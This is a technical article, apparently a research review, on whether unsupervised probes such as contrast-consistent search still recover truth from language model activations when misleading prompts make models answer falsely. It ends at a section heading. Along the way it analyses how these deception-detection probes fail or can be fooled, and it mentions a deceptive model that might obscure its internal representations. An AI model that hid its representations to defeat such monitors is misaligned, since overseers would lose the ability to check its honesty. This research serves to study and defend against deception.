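# Do Unsupervised Probes Still Find the Truth When a Language Model Is Made to Answer Falsely?

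## Reading truth from a model's activations without labels

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes which words are likely to come next. It answers a question with a likely continuation, which may be false. Researchers have therefore tried to judge whether a statement is true from the numbers a model computes internally while it processes the statement, rather than from the model's answer. Some of their methods learn from examples that people have labeled true or false, while methods called unsupervised work without these labels.

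*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known unsupervised method and reported that it stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made a model's own answers worse. Many readers took this as early evidence that researchers could tell what a model knows even when it lies. Whether the result supports that reading depends a good deal on how the method works.

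### The gap between output and activations

A capable model will normally answer "Yes" to the question "Are cats mammals?". If the prompt begins with a series of absurd questions and wrong answers, "No" may become the more likely answer, because models learn to imitate the text they are continuing. Burns and colleagues describe two other causes of false output. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. In each case the model may still compute something that separates the true answer from the false one.

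An honest context is a prompt under which the model is expected to answer truthfully. A misled context is a prompt intended to make the model answer falsely. The prescribed answer is the one the context calls for, which is the truth in an honest context and may be the opposite in a misled one.

Even when nobody misleads the model, there is some evidence that its internals carry more information about the truth than its outputs do. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared scores computed from the internals of three models with scores computed from their outputs. The internal scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an average relative gap of 40%. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found a much smaller gain. It first predicted a model's errors from its output alone and then added its internal state, measuring success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and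 1 is perfect. On multiple-choice questions, adding the internal state raised the score by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the output-based predictor was already close to perfect, it raised the score by 0.004 or less. The size of the measured gap evidently depends on how much information the output-based method extracts.

### Activations, layers and probes

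A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are its activations. GPT-J, one of the models Burns and colleagues tested, has 28 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. In a model like GPT-J, the last layer's vector at the last token determines what the model predicts as the next token.

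Other models have an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which generates the answer from the encoder's last layer. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model used often in this literature, has this design, so a researcher has to choose which part to examine. To examine the decoder, Burns and colleagues gave the question to the encoder and a candidate answer to the decoder. To examine the encoder, they gave it both the question and the candidate answer and left the decoder's input empty. Otherwise the encoder would have received the same text for both candidates, leaving nothing to compare. The choice matters under misleading prompts because the encoder processes the input before the model generates any answer.

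A probe is a small classifier that infers a property from a model's activations without changing the model. The probes discussed below are all linear. Each one multiplies every number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a score. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a vector lies along it.

Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples, which makes the probe supervised. Supervised probes work well where labels exist, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that they need labels for every concept of interest. People cannot judge the statements that one would most like to check for truth, and a probe fitted to human labels may learn what people believe rather than what is true. An unsupervised probe avoids this problem if some property of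 truth itself can replace the labels.

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

Burns and colleagues relied on the property that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that satisfies this property.

The method starts by building contrast pairs. A contrast pair is a question completed with each of its two possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One half is true and the other false, but the method receives no information about which is which. Any task with two mutually exclusive answers works, such as classifying a film review as positive or negative. The model processes each half separately, and the researcher records the last token's activation at a chosen layer, φ⁺ for the "Yes" half and φ⁻ for the "No" half.

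These two vectors differ in at least two ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. The first difference is irrelevant and probably larger, so CCS removes it by subtracting the mean φ⁺ over all the questions from every φ⁺, and separately doing the same for φ⁻.

In a toy example, each activation is a single number. Ending in "Yes" adds 10 and ending in "No" subtracts 10, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. For the questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?", the "Yes" halves have activations 11 and 9, with mean 10, and the "No" halves have −11 and −9, with mean −10. Subtracting each group's mean leaves +1 and −1 for the "Yes" halves and −1 and +1 for the "No" halves, so the remaining values depend only on whether the answer is true.

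The toy case works because one question has the answer "Yes" and the other "No". If both answers had been "Yes", both "Yes" halves would have had the value 11, as would their mean, so subtracting the mean would have removed the information about truth along with everything else. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried unbalanced data on school mathematics problems. Unsupervised probes fitted only to correct solutions did markedly worse than on balanced data, while those fitted only to incorrect solutions did as well or better. The first result is what we would expect from the toy case, but the second is not. The method also assumes that the most prominent difference left after removing the yes/no difference is the model's knowledge.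 *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that it may not be.

Next, the probe turns each centred activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the list of weights, b is the constant, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each pair yields two probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" half and p⁻ for the "No" half. CCS then adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

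consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. On its own it has a useless solution, which is to answer 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss rules that out, because it is small only when at least one half of the pair gets a probability near zero. A few pairs of values show how the losses trade off:

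| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The row with 0.4 twice shows the lowest loss possible for a probe that gives the same output for every input. If p⁺ and p⁻ both equal p, the loss is p² + (2p − 1)², or 5p² − 4p + 1, which has a minimum of 0.20 at p = 0.4. Fabien Roger compared fitted probes against this figure in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a replication of the original work. The probes sometimes had a loss above 0.20 on questions outside the training data, where they often gave both halves of a pair a very high probability, or both a very low one.

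They could still be accurate, because of how CCS arrives at its answer. It averages the two estimates of "Yes":

½ (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻))

and answers "Yes" if the result exceeds 0.5. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 that gives 0.85. An incoherent pair such as 0.9 and 0.7 still gives 0.6, and so the same answer. High accuracy is thus no proof that a probe has found something that behaves like a probability of truth.

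The search starts from random weights and can reach different solutions, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran it on a Llama 2 model from 30 random starts for each of nine datasets. On some datasets, every start gave nearly the same accuracy. But on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

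Schouten and Bloem also dropped each of the two CCS losses in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well. Average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. Blocking the all-0.5 solution by other means did not restore accuracy, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent that solution. They argue that it also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and their measurements support this. CCS therefore finds truth most easily where truth is one of the larger differences in the data, which is a weaker guarantee than its logical motivation suggests.

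A simpler method, the principal-component probe, uses variance directly. It subtracts one member of each centred contrast pair from the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It then classifies each pair by the sign of its difference along that direction, with no need for loss functions or a search. Burns and colleagues found it nearly as accurate as CCS on average, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss may matter little.

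### Which group is the true one?

Both kinds of unsupervised probe sort statements into two groups without determining which group contains the true ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) calls this the sign ambiguity. A probe has zero loss if it gives probability 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one, but also if it does the reverse. In the table above, the last row replaces each probability *p* in the first row with 1 − *p*. The last row is wrong, since cats are mammals, but it has the lower loss of the two.

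In principle, one can tell which group is the true one without labels. Burns and colleagues propose joining two statements from opposite groups with "and". The result must be false, so the group it lands in is the false one, provided the model handles the conjunction properly. In their evaluations, they instead scored the test set under both labellings and reported the higher accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still reports CCS that way. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that CCS is trained without labels but evaluated with them.

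Using the labels to choose between a probe's two possible labellings takes only one bit of information from them, but it can make the probe look better than it is. It raises even a random probe's score above 50%, because any probe that scores lower is flipped. The effect is worse in a test of lying. If a misled model answers every question falsely, a probe that simply follows the model's answers scores 0% against the truth. Choosing the better labelling on those same questions raises its reported accuracy to 100%, so a probe that tracks the model's false answers appears to detect the truth despite them. The safe approach is to choose the labelling in an honest context and keep it, as Mallen and colleagues do when they transfer a probe from one context to another.

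### Comparing contexts

A probe's accuracy depends on the cutoff between "true" and "false", and a change of prompt can shift all of its scores up or down together. Many experiments therefore report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false items above true ones.

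Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. For some comparisons, they computed the AUROC only on questions where the true answer differs from the prescribed one. On those questions, the AUROC is 1 for a probe that follows the truth and 0 for a probe that follows the prescribed answer, so a reversed ranking is evidence that the probe has picked up the prescribed answer.

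Experiments also differ in where they fit the probe. Researchers fit a frozen probe in one context, usually an honest one, and apply it unchanged in another, whereas they fit a refitted probe anew in each context. If a frozen probe stays accurate, the direction that marked truth in the honest context still marks it when the model answers falsely. If an unsupervised refitted probe stays accurate, truth is still prominent enough in the misled context for a method without labels to find it. A frozen probe can stay accurate when an unsupervised refitted probe fails, because the direction may survive while something else becomes more prominent. A frozen probe also requires a context in which the model is known to be honest, and a person worried about a deceptive model may not have one.

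### The claim, and the figures a test must report

Burns and colleagues report in their abstract that their method continues to "maintain high accuracy even when models are prompted to generate incorrect answers". They claim that an unsupervised probe on a model's activations keeps its accuracy when a misleading context lowers the model's output accuracy, the share of its own answers that are right.

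The paper describes its results as a first step towards finding out what models know as opposed to what they say. It suggests that a method like CCS might detect the lies of an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other, but acknowledges that the method was not evaluated on active lying or deception. It also says that the method can succeed only if the model is able to judge whether a statement is true and actually does so while processing it.

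A test of the claim needs more than the probe's accuracy under a misleading prompt. It should report:

- Output accuracy in the honest and in the misled context. If it does not fall, the prompt has misled nobody and the probe had nothing to withstand.
- Probe accuracy in both contexts, with a note on whether the probe was frozen or refitted and where its sign came from.
- The accuracy of a supervised probe in both contexts, as a ceiling. If the ceiling falls too, the information has gone or has taken a form that no linear probe can read.
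- The accuracy of a probe with random weights whose sign the researcher sets in the same way, as a floor.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a random baseline and a supervised ceiling. Suppose a probe stays at 70% accuracy while the model's output accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If random probes reach 68% on the same questions and a supervised probe reaches 90%, the steady 70% is weak evidence of robustness. Canavan and colleagues report both comparisons. They found that no method without labels for the task at hand performed reliably when the data contained features more prominent than truth, mostly true examples, or questions with no definite answer.

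A high supervised ceiling shows that a probe trained with labels can read truth from the activations, but not that an unsupervised probe will find it. Suppose truth shifts the activation vector by 1 along one axis, while another property that also flips within each contrast pair shifts it by 5 along a different axis. A supervised probe finds the truth axis because the labels match it and not the other. The principal-component probe picks the axis with the larger shift, and CCS, which has the same tendency, probably will too. The same information is available to all three probes, but only the labels identify the truth axis. A high ceiling also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, notes that researchers often take a linear probe to reveal features the model itself uses, and treats such inferences as open to question.

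In the fine-tuned models of Mallen and colleagues, a probe trained with truth labels can far outperform probes fitted without them. Each probe is scored by the share it recovers of the gap between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is a probe fitted to the truth in Alice's. A supervised probe trained on truth labels from Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the gap, so the truth was almost as readable there as when the model answered correctly. On Bob's hard questions, CCS fitted without labels to a mixture of both contexts recovered 15%, and the principal-component probe recovered 36%. The comparison is not exact, because the supervised figure comes from the last layer and the other two from earlier ones, but the choice of layer is unlikely to account for such a large difference in scores.

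## The first test: a prefix of absurd answers

Burns and colleagues tested their claim by putting the same seven questions, with absurd answers, in front of every test question. One answer gives human life expectancy in the United States as 10 years, another explains the telescope by saying "Eye beams are emitted by the eye", and another places the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Two of the questions have no right answer, one of which asks how many squigs are in a bonk. The test question that follows is ordinary, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. The researchers hoped that a model would imitate the wrong answers even when it could tell which answer was right.

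### Six models and ten datasets

The six models have three designs. GPT-J predicts one token after another. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder and a decoder, and UnifiedQA is T5 trained further on answering questions. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder and learn by filling in missing words, so they do not naturally produce answers. The researchers trained these two further on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and took a model's preference for "follows" over "contradicts" as its answer.

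The ten datasets cover the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topics of news articles and encyclopaedia entries, inference from one text to another, the endings of short stories, cause and effect, yes/no questions, and physical common sense. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each (500 from one smaller dataset), with the two answers equally common, and worded each example in about nine ways. They fitted the probes on 60% of the examples and tested them on the rest.

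The researchers measured output accuracy by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the two candidate answers. They shifted the cutoff until the model chose each answer half the time, because many models lean towards one answer whatever the question. After this correction, called calibration, a prefix lowers the measured accuracy only if it makes the model worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Making "negative" more likely by the same amount for every review does not lower it.

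### One model carries the result

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all datasets and wordings, first without the prefix and then with it. The supervised probe's accuracy serves as the upper bound.

| Model | Output | CCS | Principal-component probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 78.8 → 76.7 | 89.8 → 90.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 68.3 → 69.4 | 84.6 → 86.3 |
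| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 | 77.0 → 77.4 | 86.1 → 86.3 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 | 65.7 → 65.6 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 60.8 → 61.1 | 78.1 → 79.1 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 | 65.3 → 64.6 | 90.5 → 90.3 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 → 65.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 70.1 → 70.0 | 83.7 → 84.3 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

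In UnifiedQA, output accuracy fell by 9.5 points, while CCS gained 1.7 and the supervised probe stayed at about 90%. The prefix made the answers worse without making the truth any harder to read from the activations. The principal-component probe lost 2.1 points but was still more accurate than the outputs. With the prefix, CCS was 12.9 points more accurate than the model, so CCS was right and the model wrong on at least 12.9% of the questions, or 44% of the model's errors. A probe that merely repeated the model's answers could not be more accurate than the model, even if the researchers flipped its sign.

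The prefix had little effect on the other models' outputs. Across RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J and T5, average output accuracy rose by 0.2 points and CCS accuracy fell by about half a point, though GPT-J's output accuracy rose by 3.2 points. Most of the experiment therefore does not test the claim that CCS is robust. *My Reservations About Discovering Latent Knowledge*, an early critique, calls the claim underwhelming for this reason. It suggests either that CCS had avoided a rare problem or that nobody knew whether CCS was robust, because the prefix had failed on five of the six models.

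In DeBERTa, CCS lost 3.1 points and the outputs lost 0.8. In T0, CCS lost 2.6 points and the outputs lost 2.3. Burns and colleagues write in their introduction that misleading prompts lowered output accuracy "by up to 9.5%" without lowering the accuracy of CCS. That is true of UnifiedQA but not of DeBERTa or T0.

T5 offers some support. Without the prefix, its outputs were only 8.8 points more accurate than chance, and the prefix removed 2.8 of those points. That is about a third, the same share as UnifiedQA lost, and CCS again gained 1.7 points. But UnifiedQA is a retrained T5, so the two results are hardly independent.

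Sampling error cannot explain the 9.5-point fall in UnifiedQA's output accuracy. With 3,800 test questions, the researchers put the standard error of an average accuracy at no more than 1/(2√3800), or 0.8 points. DeBERTa's 3.1-point loss for CCS is probably real too, but the 1.7-point gains could easily be noise. This calculation covers only the choice of questions. The result might also vary with the prefix and the model, and the experiment has only one prefix and one model on which it clearly worked. The experiment also lacks a baseline, and *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* later showed that random probes can score surprisingly high when the sign is set this way.

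### Misled or confused?

Even in UnifiedQA, the prefix may have lowered accuracy for some reason other than its false answers. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that the models behaved similarly when the answers in the prefix were correct. They suggest that the prefix may lower accuracy because it is unlike the text the models normally handle. They give no figures for the correct version, so we do not know how much of the 9.5-point drop comes from the false answers.

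Other work makes the suggestion plausible. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that accuracy usually changed little when the worked examples in a prompt had wrong labels. GPT-J was an exception on classification tasks, where it lost nearly 10% when every label was wrong. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) measured how sensitive accuracy was to wrong labels on 17 datasets. The sensitivity was slightly negative on some, meaning that accuracy rose with more wrong labels, but it was 0.815 on a dataset of hate speech, where accuracy fell steeply.

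In those experiments, the wrong labels demonstrated a wrong way to do the task, but the absurd prefix doesn't, because none of its questions is about a review or offers a choice between two answers. Copying its answers would therefore not favour "negative" over "positive" for a glowing review. A model would have to pick up the more abstract pattern that the writer of this text gets things wrong.

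The size of the drop cannot settle whether UnifiedQA did so. Suppose the prefix confuses the model, so that it guesses on some of the questions. Guessing on 31% of them would lower its accuracy to about 71%:

0.69 × 80.4 + 0.31 × 50 ≈ 71

Now suppose that the prefix misleads the model into reversing its answer on some of the questions. Reversing 16% of the answers would have the same effect:

0.84 × 80.4 + 0.16 × 19.6 ≈ 71

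An accuracy well below 50% would rule out guessing, but UnifiedQA's accuracy stayed far above 50%. Tasks with more than two possible answers let a researcher check whether the model picks the particular wrong answer that its examples suggest, as *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) later did.

Burns and colleagues averaged UnifiedQA's predictions over the film reviews in one dataset and listed the hundred most likely tokens. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" came first, and variants such as "Neg" were also likely. With the prefix, the two labels became less likely, the variants disappeared from the list, and the top tokens were unrelated to sentiment. Many of these were numbers, as are several answers in the prefix, which the researchers take as some evidence that the model produced false text by imitating its context.

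The model seems to imitate the form of the prefix's answers rather than their falsehood. Correct answers have a similar effect, which fits this reading because a prefix with the correct life expectancy would also contain a number. A model that had learned to answer falsely should make "negative" more likely for favourable reviews and "positive" more likely for unfavourable ones, but an average over all reviews cannot reveal this swap. The researchers label the prefix condition "confusion" in some rows of their results table, and that is the safer description on this evidence.

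### The encoder and the decoder

The robust reading in UnifiedQA came from the encoder, while the decoder produces the model's answers. The researchers chose between the last layer of the encoder and that of the decoder by using whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss, which requires no labels. They used the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA, and the decoder for T0.

A probe on the encoder needs the candidate answer in the encoder's input, so it read activations for text that already contained an answer. The model produces its own answer in the decoder. If the prefix disrupts the model there, the effect cannot appear in the encoder's activations.

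The researchers also fitted CCS to the decoder, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a loss of 7.5 points compared with 9.5 for the outputs. The prefix widened the gap in CCS accuracy between the encoder and decoder from 1.1 points to 10.3. T0 fits this pattern, since its CCS probe used the decoder and lost about as much accuracy as the outputs did. DeBERTa fits less well, because it has only an encoder and CCS still lost accuracy.

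Burns and colleagues see the difference as evidence for their method. The encoder's last layer is in the middle of the network, further from the output than the decoder's last layer. They conclude that intermediate layers are more robust and less tied to the model's output, and that CCS can take advantage of this. They also found that, for T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS was more accurate in the middle of the network than at the end. If CCS were only recovering the model's answers, we would expect it to work best on the layers nearest the output.

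The same numbers can also be read less favourably. An unsupervised probe close to the point where the model determined its answer lost nearly as much accuracy as the answer itself. To detect false answers, someone would have to know beforehand which part of the model to probe. Accuracy on ordinary prompts would hardly help them choose, because the encoder and decoder were almost equally accurate there. The CCS loss did identify the right part of UnifiedQA, but one success is weak evidence that it is a reliable guide.

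The researchers report no results from a supervised probe on the decoder with the prefix, so it is unclear whether the truth became harder to read there or only less prominent.

GPT-J, which has no separate encoder, is the model in this experiment most similar in design to current chat models. The prefix did not lower its output accuracy, so its results cannot show whether a probe still finds the truth when the model is made to answer falsely. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* recommends probing intermediate layers in models like GPT-J, but that recommendation is based on a different experiment, in which distracting text followed the answer.

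### The same prefix every time

CCS may also have been robust partly because every question had the same prefix. This is an inference from how the method works, and the experiment did not test it.

Burns and colleagues centred the activations separately for each wording of the question. Suppose the prefix adds the same vector c to every activation. The mean μ that CCS subtracts also grows by c, so the result stays the same:

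(φ + c) − (μ + c) = φ − μ

In the earlier toy example, the "Yes" halves of a true and a false statement had the values 11 and 9. If a prefix adds 5 to both, they become 16 and 14, and subtracting their mean of 15 leaves +1 and −1, as before. Subtracting the mean does not remove effects that differ from question to question. For example, if the prefix instead halved the influence of truth, the values would be 10.5 and 9.5, and subtracting the mean would leave only +0.5 and −0.5.

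The outputs get a much weaker correction than the activations. Calibration shifts only one number, the cutoff between the two answers, whereas centring shifts all 1,024 numbers in UnifiedQA's activation vector. A uniform shift in the activations could therefore disturb the decoder and the model's answers without affecting CCS.

The means used to normalise the activations may also have included the test questions. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned and undated list of faults in the released code, notes that the code normalises the activations before splitting the data into training and test sets. This lets the method adjust to the prefix's effect on the same questions it is tested on, though it reveals no labels to the probe. Someone checking a single suspicious answer would not have hundreds of other questions with the same prefix to average over. Using a different prefix for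 each question would make the test harder and more realistic.

### A new probe or the old one?

Burns and colleagues do not say explicitly whether they fitted a new probe to the texts with the prefix or reused the one from ordinary prompts, but their description suggests they fitted a new one. They say the setting is the same as in their main experiment, where they fitted a probe to the training part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They also describe adding the prefix to the texts before the model computes the activations for CCS.

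If the researchers did refit the probe, the UnifiedQA result does not show that truth still lay along the same direction. The prefix could in principle have reversed the direction, and a refitted probe would have scored just as well, because they set its sign with the test labels. The supervised probe has the same limitation, since training on new labels would adjust it to any change.

A frozen probe would have revealed such a change. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting a frozen probe's results alongside those of refitted probes before drawing conclusions about how a model's representation has changed. The follow-up *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search* used stronger misleading prompts, fitted its probes on clean text and kept them frozen.

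### Does CCS merely copy the outputs?

A probe that only recovered the model's own answers would be useless for detecting false ones. The UnifiedQA result is evidence that CCS does more than this, and so is its accuracy on ordinary prompts, which averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the model's outputs. Burns and colleagues also created a case in which the outputs should contain very little useful information.

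They used DeBERTa without the extra training on inference, so the model had only learned to fill in missing words. That training selects 15% of the tokens for the model to predict, hiding most of them but leaving one in ten unchanged. So when a text has no missing words, the model's best prediction at each position is usually the word already there, which doesn't help answer a question.

The researchers also moved the answer from the end of the text to the beginning. Each text began with a statement that the following film review expressed positive sentiment, or that it expressed negative sentiment, and then gave the review. CCS still used the activation of the last token, so the review now separated the answer from the token the probe read.

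On 1,000 Amazon reviews, 60% of them for fitting and the rest for testing, CCS reached an accuracy of 93.7%. This was practically the same as the figure of about 94% for the DeBERTa model with extra training and the usual wording. For comparison, the researchers extracted the best answer they could from the outputs. They took the model's scores for the words "positive" and "negative" at the last token of each text and computed

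(s⁺(positive) − s⁺(negative)) − (s⁻(positive) − s⁻(negative))

where s⁺ stands for scores on the text that called the review positive, and s⁻ for scores on the text that called it negative. A high value counts as the answer "positive". After calibration, this method was right 71.6% of the time, so the outputs did contain some information, but 22 points less accurate than what CCS found.

The gap is good evidence that CCS does not need informative outputs. It is only indirect evidence about false answers, because nothing in this experiment pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Sentiment is also an easy task, and a "true" text here is one whose label fits the review. A model could represent that fit without representing the truth of statements in general.

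Another result counts against such a narrow interpretation. When the researchers fitted CCS to Amazon reviews and applied the probe to other datasets, its accuracy averaged 71.8%, 0.6 points higher than for probes fitted to each dataset separately. What CCS found in the reviews was evidently useful for other tasks too. But the researchers recentred the activations for each dataset, which helped adapt the probe to the new data.

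### No test of lying

Burns and colleagues left out active lying because they knew of no way to evaluate it. They suggest lie detection as a stress test for future work and expect that the method may need changes for it, for instance so that it recovers whether a text is true rather than what the model says about it.

In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge…" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Collin Burns assumes that the model is not trying to obscure its internal representations, which a deceptive model might do. Among other limitations, Burns notes that the paper does not show that CCS can detect lies by an actively deceptive model, or that it can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. The datasets can't separate these two, because the correct answer to a typical question is also the one a well-informed person would give. A probe that had found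 "what people would say" could be just as accurate, with or without the prefix.

Burns nevertheless counts the misleading prompts as evidence that CCS does something other than recover what the model says. The results for UnifiedQA's encoder support this. Burns's post also describes the experiment as prompting a model to output false text. That description is harder to accept because correct answers in the prefix had much the same effect. Burns wanted better evaluations, such as one in which models lie more explicitly.

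## Stronger misleading prompts and the baselines a probe must beat

The absurd prefix lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy by 9.5 points, which was too little to show whether the model was misled or confused. In *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting*, Nandi and colleagues (2023) looked for prompts that would lower accuracy further. They used the same ten datasets and models from the same families, except T0.

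They fitted CCS on ordinary prompts, then froze the probe so it could not adjust to the misleading ones. For comparison, they fitted a supervised probe to the same ordinary prompts and averaged the results of 100 probes with random weights.

### Four changes to the prompt

Each of the four prompts leaves the original question intact and adds one sentence.

| Added sentence | Position | Models whose outputs changed |
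|---|---|---|
| "What is the incorrect answer?" | After the question | UnifiedQA, RoBERTa, DeBERTa |
| "What is the incorrect answer?" | Before the question | UnifiedQA, T5 |
| "One of the following choices is" and the wrong answer | Before the question | All four |
| "One of the following choices is" and the right answer | Before the question | All four |

The table leaves out GPT-J, which the researchers excluded from their analysis because its outputs were right only 52.4% of the time on ordinary prompts and the added sentences hardly changed that. GPT-J is the model closest in design to current chat models, and as in the first test, it provides no evidence either way.

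For each of the other four models, at least one prompt pushed output accuracy below 50%, a drop of more than 25 points. Putting a request for the incorrect answer before the question affected UnifiedQA most, reducing its output accuracy from 85% to 27%, while CCS accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On the other two prompts that favour a wrong answer, UnifiedQA's outputs were right at most 55% of the time and CCS at least 67%.

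Guessing cannot explain an accuracy of 27%. If UnifiedQA had reversed all its answers, its accuracy would have been 15%, and reversing 83% of them gives the observed figure:

0.17 × 85 + 0.83 × 15 ≈ 27

The model evidently did what the prompt asked. Compared with the absurd prefix, this result is therefore much stronger evidence that a probe can stay accurate when the output is false. It is not evidence about deception, because the false answer is the correct reply to "What is the incorrect answer?". Later experiments came closer to testing deception by ordering a chat model to lie.

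In the text "What is the incorrect answer? Are cats mammals? Yes", the final word is a true answer to the question about cats but a wrong reply to the whole prompt. CCS mostly tracked whether the answer to the question was true. Nandi and colleagues suggest that the probe responds to the part of the text that resembles what it was fitted on and so ignores the added sentence, while the model takes it into account.

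They took activations from the final layer but do not specify whether this was in UnifiedQA's encoder or its decoder. If they used the encoder, as Burns and colleagues did, the probe again read activations computed before the model answered. They also do not say whether they recentred the activations for each misleading prompt. Doing so would have let the method adapt to a sentence that is the same every time.

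### Using disagreement to detect false answers

Nandi and colleagues propose using CCS as a falsehood detector that flags an answer whenever the probe disagrees with it. Each question has two possible answers, so when the probe and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. On ordinary prompts, CCS disagreed with UnifiedQA on 24% of questions and was right in 51% of those cases. When the prompt first asked for the incorrect answer, CCS disagreed on 70% of questions and was right in 86% of those cases.

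The accuracies and disagreement rates together determine how often only CCS or only the output was right. On the misleading prompt, CCS's accuracy was 53 percentage points higher than the outputs', and the two disagreed on 70% of questions. So only CCS was right on (70 + 53)/2 = 61.5% of questions, and only the output was right on 8.5%. The same calculation gives the other column.

| Share of questions (%) | Ordinary prompt | Asked for the incorrect answer first |
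|---|---|---|
| Both right | 71 | 18.5 |
| Only CCS right | 10 | 61.5 |
| Only the output right | 14 | 8.5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 11.5 |

By this count, CCS was right in 88% of disagreements on the misleading prompt, close to the reported 86%. On ordinary prompts it was right in 42%, well below the reported 51%. The difference is probably because the researchers calculated a figure for each dataset and then averaged them, so a dataset with few disagreements counted as much as one with many.

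The probe's 51% is better than random guessing at detecting false answers, although Nandi and colleagues describe it as no better. Only 15% of UnifiedQA's answers to ordinary prompts were false, so flagging answers at random would have been right 15% of the time. On the misleading prompt, random flagging would have been right 73% of the time because 73% of the answers were false, which largely explains why the 86% looks impressive.

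CCS flagged more of the false answers as false on the misleading prompt than on ordinary prompts (84% versus 67%), but it also wrongly flagged more of the true ones (31% versus 16%). A likely reason it caught more false answers is that those on the misleading prompt were mostly to questions UnifiedQA could answer, and CCS tends to get those right.

### Reversing every answer

Reversing every answer the model gives does nearly as well as CCS on the misleading prompt, and it requires no probe or access to the activations. The model chooses between two answers and is right 27% of the time, so reversing its answers gives 73% accuracy. CCS scored 80%, which is 53 points above the model's own answers but only 7 points above the reversed ones.

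The rule works only for someone who already knows that the model is misled. On ordinary prompts, it would reduce accuracy from 85% to 15%. Suppose half of the questions come with the ordinary prompt and half with the misleading one, and nobody knows which is which. The four options then compare as follows:

| Method | Ordinary | Misled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 85 | 27 | 56 |
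| Reverse every answer | 15 | 73 | 44 |
| Reverse only the misled answers | 85 | 73 | 79 |
| CCS | 81 | 80 | 80.5 |

CCS matches a rule that has been told which prompts are misleading. Not needing this information is an advantage, since a person checking for lies would not normally have it. But the result depends on the probe keeping the same sign on misleading and ordinary prompts.

### Where the sign came from

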